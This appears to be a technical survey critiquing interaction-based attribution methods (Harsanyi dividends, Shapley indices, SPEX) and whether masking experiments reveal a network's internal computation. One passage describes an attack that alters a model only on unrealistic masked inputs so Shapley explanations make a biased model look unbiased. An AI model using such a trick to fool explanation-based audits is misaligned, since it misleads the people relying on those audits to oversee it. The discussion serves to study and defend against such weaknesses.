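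Recursion gives a pair of inputs the same score whichever one we treat as acting on the other. In one network in the table, x₁ controls whether x₂ gets through, and in the other, x₂ controls whether x₁ gets through, but the pair scores 1 in both. So if we read a pair's score as one word acting on another, as "not" acts on the sentiment of "bad" in the flipping network, we can't tell from the score which word is acting.

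The product x₁x₂ has only one non-zero dividend, the fewest any non-constant function can have. One network computes the product with a single gate. Another squares x₁ + x₂, x₁ and x₂, subtracts the last two squares from the first, and halves the result. On the full input, this gives (4 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1. In this second network, x₁x₂ appears only as the final output. The explanation with one dividend is as sparse as possible and matches every masked output exactly, and Zhang, Ren and Lou base their claim of faithfulness on these two properties. Yet it doesn't describe how the second network computes the product.

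In the rows for dummy, efficiency, linearity and sparsity, the two networks agree for all real values of x₁ and x₂, so running them on half-faded inputs wouldn't distinguish them either. The remaining axioms, interaction distribution and the regression requirement, also restrict only the rule that computes scores from v, so they don't help. Agreement between different methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the standard single-input axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so their agreement may reflect shared axioms. An axiom would have to refer to the network's internal steps to avoid the same-v argument.

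### The case for ignoring the implementation

Many researchers consider this insensitivity a virtue. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to any two networks with equal outputs for all inputs. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs, and that nothing in this definition refers to how the network works. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can end with different weights but the same function. It would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which weights training happened to reach. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) similarly argue in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about the network's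 architecture. Game theorists didn't need to state the axiom, because a cooperative game is defined entirely by its payoffs.

For many users this is the right attitude. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. A specialist deciding whether to trust a grade wants to know whether it depended on the lesions. Someone refused a loan wants to know which parts of the application counted against them. If two networks would treat every possible applicant identically, it's hard to see what the applicant would gain from two different explanations.

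Such scores can help uncover an internal fault. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. This made them suspect a fault, but to find the cause they had to inspect the architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

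Giving up implementation invariance isn't enough to make scores faithful to the computation. Write r(z) for the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = r(r(x₁) − 1 − r(x₂)) and g = r(r(x₁ − 1) − r(x₂)).

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, but g subtracts 1 earlier than f does. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. The attributions below use a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, accumulates the network's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards layer by layer, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Its scores depend on the implementation, but nobody could tell from them that the networks differ in where they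 subtract 1.

Whether implementation invariance is appropriate depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. It suits claims about how outputs depend on inputs. But a researcher who accepts it cannot use the scores alone as evidence for "inference patterns" inside the network, unless that phrase just means patterns in the outputs. How networks compute matters in practice even when they agree on every input we have tried, because they may disagree on other inputs or respond differently to further training. He and colleagues mention audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour, where behaviour alone is weak evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their conclusion, writing that they had addressed neither the interactions between inputs nor "the logic employed by the network". Interaction indices address the interactions but still cannot reveal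 the logic.

### The impossibility theorems

Attribution scores can also fail on questions about outputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are linear and complete, where completeness is another name for efficiency. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard family of Shapley-value methods in machine learning, are examples. The paper also assumes that the model could come from a moderately rich class of functions, where we can change a function far from the input we are explaining without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The paper proves that using the scores to infer how the model behaves can then be no better than random guessing.

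An example with a single input shows the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

- The steady model outputs x.
- The bent model outputs 4x up to x = ½ and 3 − 2x after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the steady model's output and lowers the bent model's. Suppose we use the score to guess whether the output is rising, and answer "rising" with probability q when the score is 1. We are right about the steady model with probability q and about the bent model with probability 1 − q. Our average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2 whatever q is, the same as if we had ignored the score and tossed a coin.

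With several inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that sum a separate function of each input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then attribute to each input the change in its function between the baseline and the actual value, and we can bend each function in the same way.

Scoring groups doesn't solve the problem, because these models contain no interactions. Every pair and larger group has a dividend of zero, and the single-input dividends equal the scores that already failed. Even the complete list of 2ⁿ dividends is the same for a steady model and its bent counterpart, because v contains outputs only for inputs at their actual or baseline values, and these don't determine the output at x = 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their results to groups of features. They advise defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Here, two runs, at 0.9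 and 1.1, would be enough.

The theorems don't show that interaction scores misrepresent v. The dividends give the exact effect of masking "not", and for words this is often more natural to ask about than the effect of a tiny change. The theorems also don't concern internal computation. The steady and bent models are different functions, so we could tell them apart with more tests. The same-v argument applies even to networks that no test of their outputs could distinguish.

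Bilodeau and colleagues proved that being complete and linear doesn't make an attribution method's scores useful for certain questions. Later papers sometimes describe this result wrongly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both properties. Sarpong and Commey present it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

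Caraker and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about ranking features by overall importance when some are strongly correlated, with the proof checked in the language Lean. No such ranking can simultaneously reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in a definite order. Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 training runs with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem is about how scores vary between models, so it has no bearing on whether the scores describe a model's internal steps.

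In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally when an explanation is informative about a model. They assume we already know the class of functions the model belongs to and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, where complexity is the set's capacity to fit random labels. Ruling out a few candidates isn't enough. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if we also know that the tree is shallow. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative for those with small gradients and curvature.

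Sparsity can be a simplicity assumption. If we know that a network has no interactions above order three, the dividends of single inputs, pairs and triples determine every masked output. Without that knowledge, countless tables of masked outputs fit the same scores. This is a good reason to care about the sparsity theorems and experiments. But the candidates in Günther and colleagues' framework are functions, so even a perfectly informative explanation would identify only the function, not which of the networks that compute it we have.

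Some evidence also favors scoring groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can't represent certain very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas group scores can. The paper contrasts this result with the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, who assumed more complicated functions and offered no positive result for groups. The proof shows that group scores have an advantage only in describing outputs.

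### Choosing the masked inputs

The axioms take the value function v as given, so an attribution can satisfy all of them even when v is badly chosen. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that there is no consensus on how to choose v. For example, if black pixels replace the removed ones, and an image classifier tends to label pictures with random black pixels "dog", the explanation of a real dog picture may depend heavily on that tendency.

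Odd behaviour on masked inputs also makes deception possible. Yeh and colleagues describe an attack that changes a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Predictions on ordinary data stay the same, so accuracy checks may miss the change, but the Shapley values can change drastically enough to make a biased model appear unbiased.

Averaging over realistic replacements avoids most unnatural inputs but brings correlations in the data into the scores. Suppose a network outputs x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with +1 and −1 equally common. To explain the input (1, 1), we take the value function to be the average output over the data that match the visible inputs. It is 0 with no inputs visible and 1 with either or both visible. The dividends are therefore 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −1 for the pair. The network never uses x₂, so the interaction comes from the correlation in the data.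 This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because making x₂ visible can change the value function from 0 to 1.

Yeh and colleagues respond with axioms for the value function and prove that exactly one value function satisfies them. It multiplies the output on each masked input by that input's probability density, so outputs on very unlikely inputs contribute little. This blocks the attack, but the attribution then explains a mixture of the network and the data distribution. The same-v argument still holds, because two networks that compute the same function still get the same table.

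Ren, Zhou and colleagues in Zhang's group used a different criterion in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021). They argue that a baseline should remove the existing interactions without creating new ones, even if it doesn't look natural, and that the best baseline gives the simplest list of interactions. They measured, as a ratio, the strength of the effects that remain or newly appear after masking, where lower is better. On small photographs, the ratio was 0.66 for a baseline of zeros, 0.80 for average pixel values, 0.40 for realistic replacements and 0.12 for learned baselines. They chose the learned baselines to simplify the list, so a low ratio is to be expected.

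Ren, Zhou and colleagues use the example w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4, where the output is w. They call 2 and 3 the correct baselines, because setting either input to its baseline makes the whole product zero. They prove that for such a product, each incorrect baseline can double the number of interactions. The table gives their results for two choices of baseline and adds a baseline of zeros.

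| Baseline for x₁ and x₂ | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w |
| 1 and 1 | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w |
| 0 and 0 | 6w | −9w | −8w | 12w |

The single interaction in the top row matches the steps of a network that subtracts 2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂ and then multiplies. But another network could compute the same function in the expanded form wx₁x₂ − 3wx₁ − 2wx₂ + 6w. At this input its four terms are 12w, −9w, −8w and 6w, which are the scores in the bottom row. For that network, the scores from the baseline of zeros match the computation, while the "correct" baselines give one interaction in place of its four terms. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no masking experiment could show which baseline is right for which network.

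## What masking experiments on trained networks have measured

Masking experiments can show how many interactions it takes to reproduce a trained network's outputs, but they cannot identify the steps inside the network. In most of them, researchers choose about ten parts of an input to vary and leave the rest visible. They run the network on every combination of masked and visible parts (1,024 combinations for ten parts), compute the interactions, and count those above a threshold. Then they check how closely a short list of interactions reproduces all of these outputs.

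### Ten inputs and 100 interactions

Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this design to four image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4), and PointNet, which recognises objects from points in three-dimensional space. They tested the image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each category of the ImageNet dataset, the language models on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade and public health, and PointNet on 100 three-dimensional models of motorbikes.

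For the sentences, they picked meaningful words or phrases by hand. For the photographs, they masked features instead of pixels. They divided the output of an early layer into 25 blocks and chose the ten with the strongest average activation. They masked a block by overwriting it with a fixed vector. A motorbike had nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, and they masked a part by moving its points to the centre of the object.

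With ten parts, there are 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Using the L1 search for a short list, Zhang, Ren and Lou found an average of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, depending on the model. This number did not vary noticeably with model size. They then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and added a constant to correct the average error. Together, these reproduced the outputs on masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, which varied by only about 0.002 between models.

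The test of fit used more interactions than the average number of salient ones in any model. For the model with about ten salient interactions, roughly 90 of the 100 in the list were below the threshold for salience, so the R² doesn't show how well the salient interactions fit the outputs by themselves. Zhang, Ren and Lou also scored the list on the same 1,024 outputs they had extracted it from, so the R² measures compression rather than prediction. They could have tested prediction by extracting the interactions from half of the outputs and predicting the other half.

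The counts depend on the threshold, and thresholds differ between papers. Zhang, Ren and Lou used 2% of the average change in output between the fully masked and the original input. Li and Zhang used 5% of the strongest interaction for that input, or 10% in some tests. A count of 50 in one paper and 80 in another may therefore be weak evidence of which network has the longer list.

### What an R² of 0.997 rules out

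The R² of 0.997 does rule out a table with no structure. If the 1,024 outputs were independent, normally distributed random numbers, the best 100 Fourier terms would reach an R² of only about 0.43. A list that mixes AND and OR terms draws on twice as many candidates and would do somewhat better, but still fall far short of 0.997. The L1 search favors short lists, but it can't find a short list that fits well when the table doesn't have one.

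Smooth functions are a harder comparison. Suppose a system gives each of ten words a weight, adds up the weights of the visible words, and squares the total. Since xᵢ² = xᵢ when xᵢ is 0 or 1, the output is

(Σ wᵢxᵢ)² = Σ wᵢ²xᵢ + Σ 2wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. A list of 55 AND interactions, ten for single words and 45 for pairs, reproduces every output exactly. But the system never looks at a pair of words. It computes one sum and squares it, and someone reading the list would find 45 "phrases" that correspond to no step in the calculation. Any function that curves gently as more of the input appears will have a good approximation of this kind.

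The result also depends on which inputs are chosen for masking. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and an experiment with ten chosen words examines 45 of them, less than 1%. Interactions with the other words become part of the chosen words' scores. In "Her acting never fails to impress", suppose "fails" is chosen and "never" is not. Then "never" is visible in every run, and "fails" would probably get a positive score of its own, with no sign that the score depends on "never". Leaving most of the text in place does have the advantage of keeping the masked inputs closer to sentences the network might receive in use.

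In their main text, Zhang, Ren and Lou do not compare trained networks with untrained ones or with random smooth functions. Either comparison would need only another 1,024 runs per input and would show how much of the sparsity comes from training. They acknowledge that their search favours sparse lists, but reply that experiments can still test whether the lists turn out sparse in practice. The random table supports this reply, but the squared sum shows that sparsity alone doesn't make the listed interactions "inference patterns". They concede that other representations are possible and that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. They present it as a concise and intuitive way to look at that function.

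### SPEX and longer inputs

Kang and colleagues measured sparsity independently of Zhang's group. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 inputs, for which the full table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. They assume that only a few Fourier terms are large and search for those terms in three steps.

1. Choose masks so that the outputs form a small table of 256 entries, and take its Fourier transform. Each of the 256 results is the sum of a great many terms from the full transform. If few of those terms are large, many of the sums will contain exactly one large term.
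2. Find out which group of inputs that term belongs to. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of inputs switched, so that masked ones become visible and visible ones become masked. A term keeps its size but changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. After enough different switches, the pattern of signs identifies the group.
3. Subtract the term from every sum that contains it. Some sums that had two large terms now have one, so the search can continue.

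Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, to choose which inputs to switch on or off. The code can recover a group of up to about five inputs, and it tolerates some wrong signs when the group is smaller. The search takes 21,504 runs for an input of 12 to 36 parts and 43,008 for one of about 1,000.

SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. DistilBERT, a small model, classified the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions. The table gives the average R² on random masks. The columns for single inputs, pairs and triples use Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf scores up to that order, and a dash means that the scores required too much computation.

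| Input | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | SPEX | Terms in SPEX list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 | 73 |
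| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | 0.55 | 36 |

On short reviews (the first row), single-word scores with no interactions explain 84% of the variation, and adding pairs raises this to 96%. The R² of 0.997 is less surprising when the function is mostly a sum of single-word effects. The HotpotQA results are better evidence that interactions matter. With 8 to 15 sentences, single-sentence scores explain 38% of the variation, while SPEX explains 87% with 108 terms.

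That 87% is also well below 99.7%, although the lists are about equally long. Many differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Kang and colleagues masked whole sentences and left no part of the articles permanently visible. They used Fourier terms and measured the likelihood of a complete answer, whereas Zhang, Ren and Lou measured the odds of one word. Still, the 99.7% fit may be partly due to a design that changes only ten words of a prompt.

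The fit is moderate for long inputs. One possible reason is that the network depends on too many interactions for SPEX, which Kang and colleagues warn can fail when the underlying function isn't sparse. Another is that the function is sparse but the search missed some interactions. R² alone can't distinguish the two. The test masks also cover a narrow range. Each word has an even chance of being visible, so nearly every test input from a 1,000-word review keeps between 450 and 550 words. A good R² on these inputs is weak evidence that the fit is also good when only a few words are missing.

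The same experiments show how much the regression weights discussed earlier matter. On the short HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap up to pairs had an R² of −19, far worse than predicting the average output every time, while Faith-Banzhaf had 0.63. The test uses inputs that are about half masked, which Faith-Shap weights least.

Kang and colleagues' removal test covers masked inputs closer to the original. They used each explanation to pick the few parts of the input whose removal should change the output most, masked those parts, and measured the change. On reviews short enough to compute pair scores, SPEX did about as well as those scores. On HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 parts, it did better than every alternative, and on longer inputs it did better than the methods that score each part separately. This is direct evidence that the interactions identify what the output depends on.

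Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence of faithfulness. In HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained more of these sentences than those of third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences. Such matches make an explanation plausible, but they are evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the same sentences a person would, and it might answer from memory instead.

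A case study comes closer to a test on ordinary text. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle. A small Llama model made the same mistake with different interactions. It was right only 11.8% of the time, and many of its negative scores were in a final sentence about the physical strain of pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull.

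### Converting Fourier terms into AND interactions

SPEX searches for Fourier terms because dividends amplify noise, and the formula for converting one into the other shows where the amplification comes from. If F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the group T, then

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all groups T that contain S.

For "not bad", F is −0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair. The formula gives 4 × 1 = 4 for the pair, −2 × (−0.5 + 1) = −1 for "not", and −2 × (0 + 1) = −2 for "bad". These are the dividends calculated earlier. For a group of five, the multiplier is −32, which also multiplies any error in the coefficients. Kang and colleagues therefore fit the outputs in Fourier terms first and calculate AND interactions afterwards if a user wants them.

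Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that the large Fourier terms tend to be nested. For each large term, they dropped one member of its group at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also among the large terms. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, it was among them more than 80% of the time.

We'd expect nesting if a network's outputs have a compact description in ANDs and ORs, because an AND or an OR has a Fourier term for every subset of its inputs. Parity has only the term for the full group, so it produces no nesting. This result, which comes from outside Zhang's group, therefore gives some support to AND and OR terms over parity terms. The support is limited because nesting also appears whenever the list includes most of the single inputs, since those are the only smaller groups within a pair.

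ProxySPEX uses the nesting to save model runs. It masks inputs at random, trains a set of decision trees to predict the network's outputs, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. Trees suit nested interactions because each branch adds one more input to a condition. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set's accuracy, and the method needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good fit. Across four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear model without interactions. Butler and colleagues found that the trees do poorly on artificial functions that are sparse but not nested, and they warn that the interactions may misrepresent the model when the trees fit it badly.

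They describe their method as answering "what combinations of inputs matter?" and treat how the model computes with those inputs as a later, mechanistic question. This claim is more modest than Zhang, Ren and Lou's, and the evidence supports it better.

The same mathematics works when the inputs are parts of the network. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of a Llama model, which move information between words, as the players. They masked a head by setting its output to zero, and used the model's accuracy on history questions as the value function. Interactions between heads were minor in the first three layers but accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Using the interactions to decide which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than using scores for individual heads, or than the best of 5,000 random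 choices. These scores describe internal parts of the network because the experiment intervenes on those parts. They show which heads the model needs together, but not what the heads compute.

### Do the same interactions recur?

Zhang's group also argues that if interactions were an artefact of the mathematics, those found for one input or network would not recur in another. Li and Zhang tested this in 2023 on small networks for tabular data, image classifiers and point-cloud networks. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions. For inputs of one category, a "dictionary" of the 30 to 100 most frequent interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones. A recurring interaction usually had the same sign in over 80% of the inputs where it was salient, although this measure can't fall below 50%.

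Zhang, Ren and Lou repeated the dictionary test with 50 faces from the CelebA dataset and 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset, each divided into nine labelled parts. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a network that detects eyeglasses on the faces, and 68.7% of those in PointNet on the motorbikes. Nine parts allow about 1,000 AND and OR interactions, so 100 picked at random would cover about 10%.

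Random selection is a weak baseline if most salient interactions involve only one or two parts. Nine parts give only 45 single parts and pairs, and listing each as both an AND and an OR takes 90 entries. A dictionary of 100 entries could therefore contain all of these interactions, and it would cover most of the salient ones in any network that relied mainly on them.

The same problem affects Li and Zhang's comparison between networks. Two networks trained on the same task shared between 50% and 95% of their salient interactions, depending on the threshold, while random lists of the same length usually overlapped by less than 5%. But if two networks each had 50 salient interactions picked at random from the 55 single inputs and pairs that ten inputs allow, they would share about 91% of them without having learned anything in common. A fairer baseline would draw random lists with the same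 number of singles, pairs and larger groups as the real ones.

Zhang, Ren and Lou's results, broken down by order, partly answer this objection. They trained two copies of VGG-16 on different halves of a dataset of small images and checked which salient interactions in the first copy were also salient, with the same sign, in the second. Weighted by strength, over 70% of the single-input effects recurred, as did 32.75% of the order-six effects. Ten inputs contain 210 groups of six. If ten of these groups were salient in each network, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than 5%, even without requiring the signs to match. Some higher-order interactions therefore seem to reflect what the two halves of the data have in common.

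Language models agree less. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same prompt and explained their scores for the same next word. They took 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, dropped words such as articles and prepositions, and chose ten of the remaining words at random. For a given prediction, a pair of models shared 2 to 22 interactions and another 58 to 78 were not shared, so the shared fraction was at most 22 out of 80.

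The main result of Lou and colleagues is more favourable. Interactions shared between recent models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3-8B accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score, and the figure was lower for older models such as BERT-large. They summed the shared and unshared effects separately, then compared the sizes of the two sums. The unshared effects mostly cancelled because some were positive and others negative. For example, 30 unshared interactions that add 1 each and 30 that subtract 1 each contribute nothing to this measure, even though each one has an effect. When we mask some words, the positive and negative effects no longer balance, so the unshared interactions matter again.

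Lou and colleagues think the unshared interactions behave like noise. If so, most of the interactions that pass the threshold in a language model are noise, and the number of salient interactions can't be the number of the model's inference patterns. Otherwise, the models reach the same word in largely different ways. In both cases, recent models share a small core of strong, mostly low-order interactions.

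Interactions can also change within a single model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares the interactions for a multiple-choice question before and after a trivial change to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". The inputs being masked are the words of the question and options, while the template stays visible. When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions switched sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original strength. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions were unstable, with 60% to 80% unstable in individual examples.

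The researchers conclude that a model's internal logic is less stable than its answers suggest. Another explanation is that the scores are less stable than the model. Scores for large groups amplify small changes in the outputs, and the L1 search can have several equally short solutions, as it does for "not bad", so a slight change may switch it from one to another. High-order interactions were the most sensitive, as noise amplification would predict. Deciding between the explanations would require checking whether the model's internal processing changed as much as the scores did.

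The study also compared 50 open models and found that instruction tuning, larger size, using all of the model's parameters for every word, and including worked examples in the prompt each reduced sensitivity. All four mainly affected low-order interactions, which again suggests that the small groups carry most of the reliable information.

In the transfer results, a high overlap is evidence that an interaction reflects the task rather than an accident of one training run. None of these results can show that two networks work alike internally, because accurate networks for the same task should give similar outputs on many masked inputs even if their internals differ.

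### Interactions during training

Experiments that track a network during training come closest to a comparison with an untrained network. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a VGG-16 network from scratch and tracked its interactions on 200 images. Early in training, medium- and high-order interactions weakened while low-order ones strengthened. After eight passes through the data, single inputs and pairs dominated. Later, as the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order interactions grew stronger again.

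So the pattern of interactions comes at least partly from training. These curves show the relative strength of each order, but not how many salient interactions the network had at the start or how well a short list fitted its outputs. A newly initialised network might still have a fairly sparse table.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues followed language models through fine-tuning on extra examples. Most of the change came within the first 1,000 steps, when many interactions dropped below the threshold and few new ones appeared. The interactions that disappeared were mostly high-order, had positive and negative effects that cancelled almost completely, and hardly ever occurred in a second language model. Usually more than half of the surviving interactions, measured by strength, also occurred in the second model. With further fine-tuning, the models acquired many new high-order interactions that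 cancelled one another, while the gap between training and test error widened. The researchers suggest using the interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

They also predicted the next word from each type of interaction separately, and the interactions that remained gave a lower error than those that had disappeared. This was nearly certain to happen, because the effects are in log odds, and a set of interactions whose effects cancel to zero gives every target word a probability of one half. The link with test error is more informative because the definition of an interaction doesn't require it.

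Li and Zhang changed the training data instead. When they gave some examples random labels or added noise to the inputs, the trained networks' dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the same interaction more often had opposite signs on different inputs. They also recoloured bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these images could rely on colour alone, and interactions between several patches made up a smaller share of the total interaction strength than in networks trained on the original photographs.

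These experiments show that interactions depend on what a network has learned, so they are not purely an artefact of the algebra. But Li and Zhang wrote that it was "still hard to say" whether interactions are an essential explanation of a network. In their experiments, nobody knew in advance which interactions a correct explanation should contain.

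## Tests on models whose interactions are known in advance

Researchers can know the correct interactions in advance by choosing them. They write a formula such as x₁x₂ + x₃, compute interaction scores for it or for a network trained to reproduce it, and check whether the pair {1, 2} scores highest. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) already called this a standard test in *Can I trust you more?*, because the true interactions in real data are generally unknown.

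A test can specify in advance only the function a model computes, or also its mechanism, meaning the steps it uses to compute that function. If we train a network on examples of x₁x₂, we know its function, but it may compute the product from squares, and we can't tell from the formula whether it does. Nearly all published tests of interaction scores specify only the function.

### Formulas with planted groups

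Ren, Li and colleagues used formulas with 0/1 inputs, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, whose answer key contains three groups. If the key had m groups, they took the m groups with the strongest scores. They then divided the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 | Harsanyi dividends |
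|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that add and multiply | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Formulas from another earlier study | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Network trained on AND-OR formulas | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Same, with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The 1.00 in the top row is true by definition, because these formulas are sums of AND terms and the dividends are their coefficients. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 does not score triples, so on the example formula it can match at most two of the four groups, or 0.5. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair {1, 2} in x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₂x₅ half of each triple's coefficient, a total of 1.5, while each planted triple gets 1. The pair's score is correct for that index but counts as a mistake against the key.

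The result would reverse if the planted interaction were a single OR of ten inputs. Its dividends are all equally strong, so ranking them by strength would put the group of all ten inputs first only by chance.

Ren, Li and colleagues assumed that the trained networks had the same patterns as the formula, but they didn't check whether any part of the network computes an AND. The 0.97 shows that the network closely reproduced the formula's outputs.

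### A benchmark made for one method

*How does this interaction affect me?* introduced ArchDetect, an interaction detector, and tested it on four formulas with 40 inputs. ArchDetect measures the joint effect of each pair of inputs once with all other inputs at their actual values and once with all of them masked, then averages the squares of the two results. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a planted pair ranks above an unplanted one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

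| Method | Products of pairs | Two 20-way ANDs | Same, but one requires its inputs to be masked | 3-way AND with one masked input, plus a 20-way AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

I don't think the axioms are the reason the two axiomatic indices did so much worse here. Each AND raises the output by 2, from −1 to 1, so the exact Shapley interaction score of a pair inside a 20-way AND is 2/19, and the exact Shapley-Taylor score is 2/190. Unplanted pairs score exactly zero. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of their exact scores would therefore put every planted pair above every unplanted pair in all four formulas.

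The failure probably comes from estimating the scores. A table for 40 inputs has about a trillion entries, so researchers have to sample contexts. For Shapley-Taylor, a pair in a 20-way AND shows an effect only if the other 18 members come before it, which happens in one random order out of 190. Fumagalli and colleagues note that each update of such an estimate takes many model runs. The last column fits this explanation. It has three planted pairs from the small AND and 190 from the large one, and an estimate that detected the three but missed the 190 would have an AUC of 0.508.

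The formulas also suit ArchDetect, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a formula includes a four-way AND that requires x₁ and x₂ to be visible and x₃ and x₄ to be masked. ArchDetect finds no interaction for the pair {1, 3}, because x₄ blocks the AND when everything else is visible and x₂ blocks it when everything else is masked. The exact Shapley interaction score is −1/3. The ArchDetect paper assumes that mixed interactions among more than three inputs are too unlikely to matter. That may be true of words and blanks, but the benchmark then rewards a method for making the same assumption as its formulas.

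### Networks trained on planted pairs

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced Integrated Hessians in *Explaining Explanations*. The method applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores, attributing each input's score to the other inputs. To test it, they trained networks on sums of ten pairwise terms over five inputs, with coefficients ranging in size from 10 to 1, and compared the method's ranking of the pairs with their ranking by coefficient size.

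Both Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index ranked the pairs perfectly when averaged over many inputs. On individual inputs, their rank correlations with the true ranking were 0.991 and 0.992 when the terms were products, but only 0.313 and 0.271 when they were maximums and minimums.

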